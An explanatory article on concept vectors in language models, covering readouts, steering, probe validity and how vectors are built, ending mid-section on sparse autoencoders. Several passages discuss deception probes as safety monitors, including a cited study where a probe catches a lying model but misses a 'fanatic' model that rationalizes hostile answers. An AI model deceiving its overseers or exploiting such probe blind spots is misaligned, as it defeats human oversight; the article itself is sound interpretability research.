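# Concept vectors in language models: how to test whether they show what the model represents

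## What a concept vector is and what it is used for

A concept vector is a direction in the internal activity of a neural network that researchers take to stand for a human concept, such as desperation, honesty or refusal. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the vector is a list of a few thousand numbers. Researchers compare it with the numbers the model computes while processing a text to estimate how strongly the concept is present. They also add it to those numbers to see how the model's output changes. The field uses "concept" loosely. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) uses it for any regularity a model learned in training, described in terms people can understand, with examples ranging from words starting with "anti-" to legal terminology.

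### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and a stack of 36 layers, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A language model first looks up a list of numbers for each token in the text. These lists pass through the layers, and after the last layer the model turns the final token's list into a probability for every possible next token. To write a reply, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

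Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the feed-forward part transforms the list at each token separately. Each part computes something from the list and adds the result to it, rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A late layer can therefore use what an early layer added, unless a layer in between has deleted it.

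The activation at a given token and layer is the residual stream at that point, represented as a list of numbers. In gpt-oss-120b, the list has 2,880 numbers. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) lists 18 models with 24 to 80 layers and activations of 2,880 to 8,192 numbers. A prompt of 1,000 tokens produces about 104 million numbers across all layers of gpt-oss-120b, and none of them is labelled. Looking at them one at a time does not help much because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour from completely different individual numbers. This is one reason researchers look for directions.

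### Directions, projection and cosine similarity

A list of 2,880 numbers gives a point in a space of 2,880 dimensions, just as three numbers give a point in ordinary space. Nobody can picture 2,880 dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same as in three, so a model with three-number activations is enough to show how the arithmetic works.

Suppose that in this toy model, texts about desperate people have an average activation of (3, 2, 1) and neutral texts have an average of (1, 0, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives (2, 2, 1), an arrow from the neutral average to the desperate one. This arrow is the simplest kind of concept vector for desperation. Its length is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3.

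Suppose a new text produces the activation (2, 1, 2). Its projection on the vector measures how far it extends in the vector's direction. To calculate the projection, we multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products and divide by the vector's length, which gives (4 + 2 + 2) / 3 ≈ 2.67. When researchers use the projection to measure how present the concept is, it is a readout. Cosine similarity also divides by the length of the activation, which here is 3, and gives 0.89. It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the activation and the vector. The activation (1, −2, 2) scores zero on both measures because it is at a right angle to the vector. Doubling the first activation to (4, 2, 4) doubles its projection to 5.33 but leaves its cosine similarity at 0.89. The two measures can therefore rank the same texts differently, so a "score" on a concept vector is hard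 to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

In a space of thousands of dimensions, unlike in three, two directions picked at random are almost always nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity is typically about one divided by the square root of the number of dimensions, or 0.02 for 2,880 dimensions. A similarity of 0.2 looks small, but it is ten times that typical value. Real activations do not spread evenly over all directions, so the baseline for a given model has to come from that model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers took near-perpendicular concept vectors as a sign of meaningful structure, until others observed that random vectors are nearly perpendicular too.

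At most 2,880 directions in gpt-oss-120b can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of concepts a model could store as directions and still recover linearly can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this is useful only if concepts correspond to directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, explain that if the hypothesis is true, one could interpret a model by computing its concept directions and control it by intervening along them. The design of the models gives some reason to expect the hypothesis to hold. Layers take in the residual stream through weighted sums of its numbers, so the next layer can use a concept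 that lies along a direction without decoding it first.

Research on concept vectors began with single words. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) found that, in the vectors an early language model had learned for words, pairs in the same relation differ by roughly the same offset. For example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is very close to the vector for "queen". On 8,000 grammatical questions such as "good is to better as rough is to what?", this arithmetic gave the right word almost 40% of the time, while guessing would be right only a small fraction of a percent of the time.

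The offset in the famous "king − man + woman" example exists, but it is a good deal weaker than the textbook version suggests. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) reports that the standard software excludes the three words in the question from its possible answers. Without that restriction, accuracy on a widely used analogy test fell from 0.74 to 0.21, mostly because the nearest word is usually one of those three, as "king" is for "king − man + woman".

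Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on the activations of each layer of a network, without changing the network itself. A linear probe for a concept also yields a concept vector, since the weights it learns are a direction. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the output. But a probe can also do well on layers that have learned nothing. In a small digit-recognition network that had not yet been trained, the random layers alone reduced the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

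*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) turned the probe into a test of what a classification network responds to, called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, plus a set of random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart at one layer. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary. A zebra picture's sensitivity to stripes is the rate at which the network's "zebra" score changes when the picture's activation moves a tiny step along the vector. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures whose sensitivity is positive, so 80 pictures out of 100 give 0.8, however large or small each effect is. TCAV goes beyond a probe because its score depends on how the network's output responds to the direction as well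 as on whether a classifier can find one.

The name "linear representation hypothesis" caught on later, which Lee and colleagues credit to a 2022 paper by Elhage and others, *Toy Models of Superposition*. They count two new papers using the term in that year and 447 in 2025. They also list exceptions, such as days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. In their view, the hypothesis is neither true nor false in general, because it can hold for one concept at one layer of one model, on one set of texts, and fail for the next. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly calls it a family of hypotheses. The hypothesis is therefore a good reason to try the method, but it is not evidence that a particular concept has a direction in a particular model.

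### Reading and steering

*Representation Engineering* (2023) divided work with such vectors into "reading" and "control". The usual word for the second is now steering.

A concept vector can be used to read a model's activations without changing how the model runs. For example, a user might tell a chatbot about going 18 months without work, running out of savings and just receiving an eviction notice, without using the word "desperate". A researcher with a desperation vector can run the message through the model, take the activation just before the reply begins and project it on the vector. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of emotion vectors in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, used much the same method.

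Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's activations on the prompt "Hate" from those on the prompt "Love". They then added a multiple of the difference at one layer while the model continued the words "I hate you because". This changed the continuation from "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen" to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." In the toy model, adding the desperation vector (2, 2, 1) to the activation (1, −2, 2) gives (3, 0, 3). The projection on the desperation vector rises from 0 to 3, and every later layer computes from the changed activation. The effect of steering can be large. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of the small model GPT-2-XL raised the share of outputs containing wedding-related words from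 about 2% to more than 90%.

Researchers often use one vector for both detection and steering, but the direction that best detects a concept (a reading vector) may differ from the one that best makes the model express it (a writing vector). Suppose the second number in the toy model varies widely among both desperate and neutral texts. A detector should give it little weight because it is mostly noise. But its average still differs between the two groups, so a push from one group towards the other should include it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this kind of difference in three language models for truthfulness and for the sentiment of Yelp reviews. They compared a graded series of directions, from the plain difference between the two averages to one corrected for the spread within each group, and matched the pushes by how much they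 disturbed the model on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering favoured directions closer to the plain difference than detection did. A vector's success at detection or steering is therefore only weak evidence that it will work well for the other.

### Why not just ask the model?

The text a model produces may not show what it is computing. If a model is asked why it gave an answer, its explanation is more text from the same process. Feldhus and Kopf summarize a series of studies which found that such explanations are more plausible than those from other methods but are not guaranteed to be faithful, meaning they may not describe the computation that produced the answer. A readout does not depend on what the model writes about itself.

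Projecting activations on a concept vector also takes very little computation. The model already computes the activations when it runs, and projecting one of them on a vector takes 2,880 multiplications in gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI describes as using 5.1 billion parameters for each token. A developer could do this for every token of every conversation. The main practical requirement is access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for most commercial systems.

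### Where the label comes from

Interpreting the measurement is harder. The subtraction that produced (2, 2, 1) returns a vector for any two sets of texts, and Kim and colleagues note that even a randomly chosen set of images yields one. To guard against this, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with new random images, and kept only concepts whose TCAV scores consistently differed from 0.5. This removes vectors that reflect only noise, but it does not establish that a remaining vector tracks the concept it is named after. When they sorted images of stripes by a vector made from photographs of "CEOs", pinstripes ranked highest, possibly because of the suits and ties in such photographs.

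The people who assembled the picture set chose the word "CEO". *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) points out that naming a vector after its examples assumes that the name fully and accurately describes what the vector encodes, although a vector named "striped" may encode striped and red together.

Researchers had long assumed that the difference between the word vectors for "man" and "woman" encodes gender. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that the same difference, applied to "apple", gives "apples", and that it solves 76% of the singular-to-plural questions in a standard test. Given what Nissim and colleagues found about the software, it is more likely that the difference hardly moves "apple", and that "apples" is the nearest word the program is allowed to return, than that the difference encodes plurals.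 A good score on a test of plurals therefore does not show what the vector encodes, and neither would a good score on a test of gender.

Researchers can also miss something a model represents if they look for it in the wrong terms. Lee and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Neel Nanda and others on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held "my piece" or "your piece" reached 99% accuracy, while probes for black or white pieces reached only 62–75%. The model represented the board linearly, but in terms of whose turn it was. Researchers who tried only the black and white probes could have wrongly concluded that it had no linear representation of the board.

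A model's weights contain no list of concept names to check a vector's label against. Sofroniew and colleagues removed some unrelated variation from their emotion vectors but still expect traces of the example stories to remain. If a vector made from stories about desperate people partly measures storytelling, bad news, or talk of money, its readout will still rise on the eviction message, and the number will look the same as if the vector measured only desperation.

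## Deciding what the vector is claimed to show

If a desperation vector partly measures storytelling, the claim that it measures desperation alone is false, but the claim that desperate messages score higher on it than neutral ones may still be true. Papers often don't make clear which kind of claim they are making. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them. The wording of roughly half could suggest more than the experiments supported. For example, readers can take "encodes" as a causal claim when the experiment only found a correlation. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

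### Six claims about a deception vector

Suppose a researcher wants a vector for deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes one method, which starts from simple facts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. Half of the prompts tell the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other half tell it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The response begins with the same words in both cases. The researcher subtracts the model's average activation for the honest prompts from its average for the deceptive prompts and labels the result "deception". The table lists claims people might make about this vector, roughly from weakest to strongest.

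| Claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| The information can be decoded | On new texts, deceptive answers score no higher than honest ones |
| The direction is reproducible | A second set of facts gives a vector that points elsewhere or ranks texts differently |
| Adding the vector changes the output | The model deceives no more often than it does with a random vector of the same length |
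| The model itself uses the direction | The model deceives just as often after ablation, which removes the part of its activations that lies along the vector |
| The vector stands for deception and no other concept | The score rises when something else changes, such as when an honest speaker becomes hostile |
| All this holds on the texts where people will apply it | The vector works on statements about whales but not on an AI agent's reports about its own work |

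The first claim is weak because it is almost always true for some decoder. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under a mild assumption, a model's activations contain exactly as much information about a property as the original sentence does. So if deception can be detected from the text, it can also be detected from the activations. The interesting finding is that a decoder as simple as a projection can detect it.

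If the projection fails, the information may still be present in another form. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example in which two rare concepts share a single number. One adds 1 to it and the other subtracts 1. A rule that treats positive values as the first concept and negative values as the second is wrong only when both occur together, so it becomes almost perfect as the concepts become rarer. But the best linear readout never explains more than half of the variation in either concept.

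Activations can also contain information that the model does not use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that this information may be left over from earlier processing and that later layers may never access it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tests directions that predict capitulation, where a model gives in and changes its answer. In one small model, a direction predicted capitulation with a score of 0.632, clearly better than chance, but ablating it did not change the model's behaviour. In another model, ablating a direction that scored 0.778 reduced the rate of changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. A null result like the first is evidence against use, but it is not conclusive, because the model may have another way to produce the same behaviour.

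Steering has the opposite problem. Joshi and colleagues point out that a vector that reliably changes behaviour may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model does not normally take. If adding the deception vector makes a model lie, the mechanism may differ from the one the model uses when it lies without steering. Establishing one of the six claims therefore does not necessarily establish the ones below it. Shi and colleagues make the same point about their own, different six-level scale.

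The last claim is false often enough that researchers should not assume it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes that seemed to detect whether a statement was true but did badly on negated statements. The probes had probably learned something that correlates with truth in their training sets but not in general.

### Reliability and validity

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with their tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that they use the word "construct" for a quantity that, unlike height, nobody can measure directly. A measurement of a construct is reliable if repeat measurements agree, and valid if it measures the thing it is named after. If the deception vector really measures whether the prompt contains the word "deceptive", its scores will be reliable but not valid as a measurement of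 deception. Scores that are mostly noise cannot be valid measurements of anything. Validity also comes in degrees and depends on context, as *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) notes, so a vector might be valid for chat but not for computer code.

Researchers can't compare a measurement directly with the construct it is meant to measure, so they look at how measurements relate to each other. Two deception vectors made in different ways should agree (convergent validity), and they should agree with each other more than with a vector for hostility (discriminant validity).

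*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows with simple arithmetic that high accuracy does not establish discriminant validity. Suppose one vector gives every deceptive text a score of 1 and every honest text a score of 0. A second vector does the same but adds 0.5 whenever the text is hostile, so deceptive texts score 1 or 1.5 and honest texts score 0 or 0.5. Both vectors rank every deceptive text above every honest one, so both look perfectly accurate, even though the second also responds to hostility.

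Klein found the same thing in practice with restaurant reviews. He trained many linear readouts to score the service, using reviews in which opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. Several readouts from one model, Qwen2.5-7B, were statistically tied for the highest accuracy. When only the opinion of the food changed, the service scores from these readouts moved by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service.

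Researchers can ask the same questions about the measures they use to judge concept vectors. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) did this for two families of measures in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*. Faithfulness measures record how much the model's output changes when researchers disturb a concept's direction. Readability measures estimate how easily people could understand the concept, mostly from whether the words associated with it are similar in meaning. Li and colleagues applied both to 200 concepts from a small model, Pythia-70M. Half were single neurons, and half came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained without labels to break activations into many directions that are each rarely active.

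They required a reliability of at least 0.9, which means that no more than a tenth of the variation in scores comes from random error. Four measures failed:

- **LLM-Score** asks a language model to describe a concept and then to predict, from the description, where the concept is active. Running it twice gave results that differed too much.
- **GRAD-Loss** is the rate at which the model's prediction error changes as the activation moves along the concept's direction. It varied too much from one set of texts to another.
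- **IN-UCI and IN-UMass** use how often a concept's top words occur together. They had the same problem as GRAD-Loss.

LLM-Score otherwise performed well. It correlated at 0.54 with people's ratings of how readable a concept's input words were, and the best measure reached only 0.56. Averaging several runs might make it usable, but each run costs about $1 per concept.

The remaining measures passed the validity checks less convincingly than the reliability checks. Faithfulness measures had an average correlation of about 0.5 with one another and 0 to 0.3 with readability measures, which looks like the right pattern. But the change in prediction error after ablation correlated more strongly with a readability measure (0.27) than with one of the other faithfulness measures (0.13). Faithfulness may not be a single property, so a paper that reports a vector as faithful should say which measure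 it used.

### Three senses of "linear representation"

The idea that a model represents a concept as a direction is ambiguous too. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three senses:

- **Subspace:** pairs of words that differ only in the concept all differ in the same direction.
- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept's value.
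- **Intervention:** adding a vector changes the concept without changing other concepts.

Their theory concerns the model's last step, which compares the final activation, λ, with a vector γ for each word in the vocabulary. A word's probability is proportional to exp(λ·γ), where λ·γ is the projection of λ on γ before dividing by the length of γ. "King" and "queen" are a counterfactual pair, meaning two outputs that differ only in the concept, here gender. The model's preference for one over the other is

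log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ·γ("queen") − λ·γ("king") = λ·[γ("queen") − γ("king")].

In the subspace sense, the difference in brackets points the same way for every such pair. If this holds, multiplying λ by that shared direction measures how strongly the model favours the female word, so the subspace sense implies the measurement sense.

Adding the same direction to λ may change more than the intended concept. Suppose the direction from male to female words is (1, 0) and the direction from English to French words is (1, 1). Adding the reading vector, (1, 0), to λ raises the preference for both female words and French words by 1. Adding the writing vector, (1, −1), raises the preference for female words by 1 without changing the preference for French words.

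Park and colleagues connect a concept's reading vector to its writing vector with a causal inner product, a way of measuring angles that puts concepts at right angles if they can vary independently, as gender and language can. The model's probabilities don't determine the ordinary angles, because one can stretch the word vectors and compensate in the activations without changing any probability. Under certain assumptions, the causal inner product converts each reading vector into its writing vector. Park and colleagues estimate this conversion by computing the covariance matrix of the word vectors across the vocabulary and multiplying the reading vector by its inverse.

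In LLaMA-2, a model with 7 billion parameters, the counterfactual pairs pointed in a common direction for 26 of 27 concepts. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. Adding the male-to-female writing vector after "Long live the" made "queen" replace "king" as the most likely next word. The preference for "King" over "king" did not change, so the intervention did not affect capitalization.

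The evidence from angles is weaker. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles Park and colleagues report occur almost everywhere, even where they should not.

None of this proves anything about a deception vector. The method requires concepts with two values that single words can express, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such word pairs. The theory also doesn't cover the intermediate layers, where researchers often look for concept vectors. Researchers therefore have to test measurement and intervention separately for deception.

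### Deception in the text and deception in the model

All of these tests need ground truth, meaning cases where the right answer is known. But "deception" could refer to what the text contains or to what the model represents, and these can differ. If a user asks a chatbot to summarize a phishing email, the email is deceptive but the summary may be honest. A chatbot might also give a false date because it has the date wrong, which is a mistake rather than a lie.

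Most tests use labels that describe the text because these are easy to get. People can read a text and agree on what it contains, and a researcher who wrote the instruction to deceive already knows the label. Klein, for example, states that his measures concern what a score tracks in the text, not what the model computes with it. But someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is lying needs ground truth about what the model computes, and no reader can get that from the sentence alone.

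*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares a "liar" model with a "fanatic" model that rationalizes its hostile answers. A probe flagged both models every time when researchers gave them hostile responses written in advance, but when the models wrote their own responses, it caught the liar and missed the fanatic. Testing only on prewritten text would have made the probe seem to work on both.

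A test can get closer to what the model represents by first finding out what the model believes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions and then pressed them to change their answers. The best type of probe had a 98% chance of scoring a random deceptive case above a random honest one. This method is better than labelling the text, but it still takes the model's first answer as evidence of what it believes.

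A vector that shows what the model represents should also reflect the model's mistakes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. If a model mistakes a sarcastic remark for a lie, a good deception vector should give the remark a high score, but a test based on text labels would count that as an error. Perfect agreement with text labels is therefore not quite the right goal, and the most informative cases are those where the model's interpretation differs from the label.

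### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers think much of this is unnecessary. In their view, if a vector detects more lies than the alternatives, it doesn't matter what it "really" measures. They think researchers should choose a task that stands in for their ultimate goal and judge methods by how well they perform on it. Joshi and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Neel Nanda and others, and some laboratories have moved towards it.

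The best argument for judging a vector by its usefulness is that usefulness is harder to fake. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers compare interpretability methods mainly with each other, which they call "grading on a curve". They want comparisons with ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, which often beat interpretability methods at steering on the AxBench benchmark. A vector could have an elegant interpretation and still steer a model less well than a one-line instruction. Besides usefulness, their criteria include whether a method identifies components that cause the behaviour and whether changing those components leaves unrelated behaviour intact.

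Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would work on the task but fail elsewhere. They accept that exploration may only need a method that works, but think safety-critical uses require knowing why the method works and when it will stop working. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, similarly want claims about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, partly so that they can reveal problems before they occur.

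Which side is right depends on whether anyone will notice the vector's mistakes. If a developer uses a vector to make a chatbot more polite, they can read the replies to see whether it works, and what the vector means hardly matters. If the vector is meant to detect deception, the most important cases are lies that nobody has caught, and the developer can't count how many of those it misses. Relying on the vector for those cases means assuming that it still measures what it measured in the tests, and the developer needs evidence for that assumption.

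## Building the vector

What a vector measures depends first of all on how someone built it. The researcher has to choose the example texts, what to compare them with, which tokens and which layer to take activations from, how to turn the activations into a direction, and whether to clean up the result. Sofroniew and colleagues built their emotion vectors for Claude Sonnet 4.5 like this:

1. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
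2. For each word, they had Sonnet 4.5 write 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in total. They read a random sample for 30 of the emotions to check that the emotion was really there.
3. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the residual stream over all tokens from the 50th onwards, because the emotion should be apparent by then.
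4. They averaged these activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions.
5. They ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model, found the main directions along which those activations vary, and removed these directions from each vector.
6. They repeated this at every layer but mostly used the vectors from about two-thirds of the way through the model.

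If m(e) is the average activation for emotion e, the fourth step gives

v(e) = m(e) − [m(1) + m(2) + … + m(171)] / 171.

### Choosing the texts

Generated stories are easy to produce and already labeled with the emotion the researchers asked for. Using the same 100 topics for every emotion also keeps the topic from revealing the emotion. But the stories contain whatever the model associates with the emotion word. If Sonnet 4.5 tends to write about debt when asked for desperation, debt becomes part of the desperation vector. "Bankrupt" is one of the five tokens whose probability the vector raises most directly. That could be because bankrupt people are often desperate, or because the vector partly measures money trouble.

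In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built vectors for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, starting from descriptions rather than single words. They gave a language model the name of a trait and a short description of it. The model wrote pairs of instructions, one asking for the trait and one for its opposite, along with questions likely to bring the trait out. The model under study then answered the questions under both kinds of instruction. Another model scored the answers, and the researchers discarded those that didn't follow the instruction. The persona vector is the average activation over the answers that show the trait minus the average over those that don't.

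Other people can read a description and disagree with it, whereas the single word "desperate" leaves the definition to the model. Persona vectors also come from the model's own answers, while the emotion stories are about fictional characters, so persona vectors are a more natural choice for studying how a chatbot itself behaves. But the model is told to be evil for one group of answers and good for the other, so the vector may partly measure playing a villain on request, which is different from turning malicious without being asked.

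### Labelling by the truth or by the model's answers

When the texts have right and wrong answers, the researcher can sort them by the correct answer or by the model's answer. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) sorted by the model's answer in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*. They studied syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. A syllogism is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, even if the conclusion is absurd. For example, the premises "all canines are cats" and "all canines are dogs" lead to the conclusion "some dogs are cats". To build a vector for validity, they put a syllogism in the "valid" group whenever the model called it valid, even if that was wrong, because they wanted to find out what the model treats as valid.

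However, the model's mistakes can reintroduce a confound into texts that the researchers had balanced. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged all the valid syllogisms with plausible conclusions, but only 61% of those with implausible ones. Among invalid syllogisms, it correctly judged 68% of those with plausible conclusions and 98% of those with implausible ones. With equal numbers of each kind, about 68% of the syllogisms it called valid would have plausible conclusions, compared with 33% of those it called invalid. A difference in means between these two groups would therefore partly reflect plausibility.

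The validity vectors were indeed similar to plausibility vectors, which Bertolazzi and colleagues made from a separate task where models judged single statements true or false. The average cosine similarity was 0.53 to 0.64 across two models and two styles of prompting. The validity vectors' similarity to a vector for whether one term is more general than another was 0.10 to 0.13. The labelling can't be the whole explanation, because the validity and plausibility vectors were still similar when Qwen3-14B reasoned step by step, even though plausibility then had almost no effect on its accuracy.

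The choice of labels depends on the claim. Labels should record whether each argument is actually valid if the goal is to find invalid arguments, or the model's answers if the goal is to learn which arguments the model treats as valid. The choice makes little difference if the model is nearly always right. With either kind of label, an activation taken just before the answer may partly represent the word the model is about to output.

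### Choosing what to compare them with

Subtracting the average over all emotions removes whatever the stories have in common, such as narrative prose, Claude's writing style and the presence of a character with strong feelings. This addresses the worry that the desperation vector mostly measures storytelling, but it also makes every vector depend on the list of emotions. Adding 50 words for joy to the list would change the desperation vector even if the desperation stories stayed the same. The 171 vectors add up to zero, so the desperation vector points away from other emotions as well as towards desperation, and it makes tokens such as "pleased" and "enjoyed" less likely. The vectors also leave out anything that all 171 emotions share, so they are a poor choice for detecting emotion in general.

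Nicolson and colleagues show how much the negative examples can matter. They trained an image classifier to recognize melanoma and built vectors for features that dermatologists look for, such as regular or irregular patterns of blood vessels. With random skin images as the negative examples, the linear classifiers that defined the vectors were only 50–65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Using images labelled as lacking the feature raised the accuracy to 60–75%.

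The second set of vectors looked better but was harder to interpret, because vectors for opposite concepts were often the most similar to each other. The vector for regular blood vessels had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for irregular vessels, and zero or less with all the others. Nicolson and colleagues suspect this is because both vectors had the same negative examples. Suppose the first number in a toy model measures whether vessels are visible and the second how regular they are. Images with regular vessels average (2, 1), those with irregular vessels (2, −1) and those without vessels (0, 0). Subtracting the average for images without vessels from the other two gives (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6 because both mostly measure whether vessels are visible. Subtracting the irregular average from the regular one gives (0, 2), which measures only regularity.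 Nicolson and colleagues did not trust either set of medical vectors.

Concepts are sometimes entangled because of what the model learned. Nicolson and colleagues trained three networks, each on a different set of computer-generated images of coloured shapes. In the first set, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red, and in the third, red and triangles always appeared together. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

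In the second network, "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", even though only the stripes and the shape determined that class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that it probably wasn't using redness, despite the high score, which they attributed to the overlap between the vectors. They recommend checking that vectors for related concepts have the expected relationships before interpreting any of them. In these networks, "red" also pointed away from "blue" and "green", much as the desperation vector points away from contentment.

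### Choosing the tokens and the layer

The emotion vectors are averages over most of a story, which smooths out the effect of individual words. Persona vectors are averages over the model's answer. Bertolazzi and colleagues used only the last token before the model's answer, when the model has read the whole argument and is about to judge it. Using a single token is a good choice when the researcher knows where the model must have the information, but it makes the vector more sensitive to whatever else the model is computing at that token, including its choice of the next word.

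The position at which the vector is read also matters. Sofroniew and colleagues tested eight messages for which they expected the reply to express a different emotion from the user's, such as an enthusiastic plan to drive through the night without sleep. Emotion scores at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, had a correlation of 0.87 with scores on the reply itself, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. The colon is therefore the better place to measure the emotion the model is about to express.

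A vector can respond to different things depending on the layer it comes from. In early layers, the emotion vectors responded to an emotion word about equally whether the user said they were or were not feeling the emotion. By the late layers, the score had dropped to nearly zero when the user said they were not feeling it. A desperation vector from an early layer might therefore mostly detect words about desperation.

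Nicolson and colleagues found that vectors for the same concept from neighbouring layers of an image network could lead to opposite conclusions. The vector for a cross had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although classifiers could detect crosses with over 93% accuracy at every layer. In ResNet-50, 14% of the combinations of class and concept they tested showed a reasonable amount of disagreement between layers.

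Nicolson and colleagues also proved that two vectors at different layers can have exactly the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers is a linear function plus a function that repeats each time the activation moves by the first vector. Real networks are unlikely to have this form, so they recommend building vectors at several layers. A researcher who picks the best layer should choose it using different texts from the ones used to report how well the vector works, since the best of 60 layers will look good partly by luck.

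### Turning activations into a direction

Suppose a researcher has n activations from texts with the concept, p(1) to p(n), and n from texts without it, q(1) to q(n). The simplest estimator is the difference in means:

v = [p(1) + … + p(n)] / n − [q(1) + … + q(n)] / n.

It assumes that the groups differ, on average, only in the concept. It ignores how widely the activations vary within each group.

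A linear probe usually means logistic regression. It gives each activation h a probability of containing the concept,

P(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·h − b)),

and chooses the weights w and the number b to minimize

−average of [y log P(h) + (1 − y) log(1 − P(h))] + (λ/2)|w|²,

where y is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others. The concept vector is w. The last term penalizes large weights, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. This method assumes that a flat boundary separates the groups well, and that the features that separate them in the training texts will also do so elsewhere.

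If the texts come in matched pairs, a third method is to take the differences d(i) = p(i) − q(i) and find their first principal component, which is the direction v of length 1 that maximizes

(d(1)·v)² + … + (d(n)·v)².

Using the first principal component of the differences assumes that the concept accounts for most of the variation in them, and the result can be badly wrong if it doesn't. Suppose two pairs have the differences (2, 3) and (2, −3). In both, the concept adds 2 to the first number, and the difference in means is (2, 0). But the sum of squares is 8 along the first axis and 18 along the second, so the first principal component is (0, 1), at a right angle to the concept. The method also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "more" of the concept. Standard software subtracts the average difference first, which would remove the concept entirely in this example, so researchers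 sometimes swap the order of the texts in a random half of the pairs.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need labels at all. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, describe the standard design. An encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list of numbers, a, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from it:

a = σ(hE + c), and h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₖdₖ + b.

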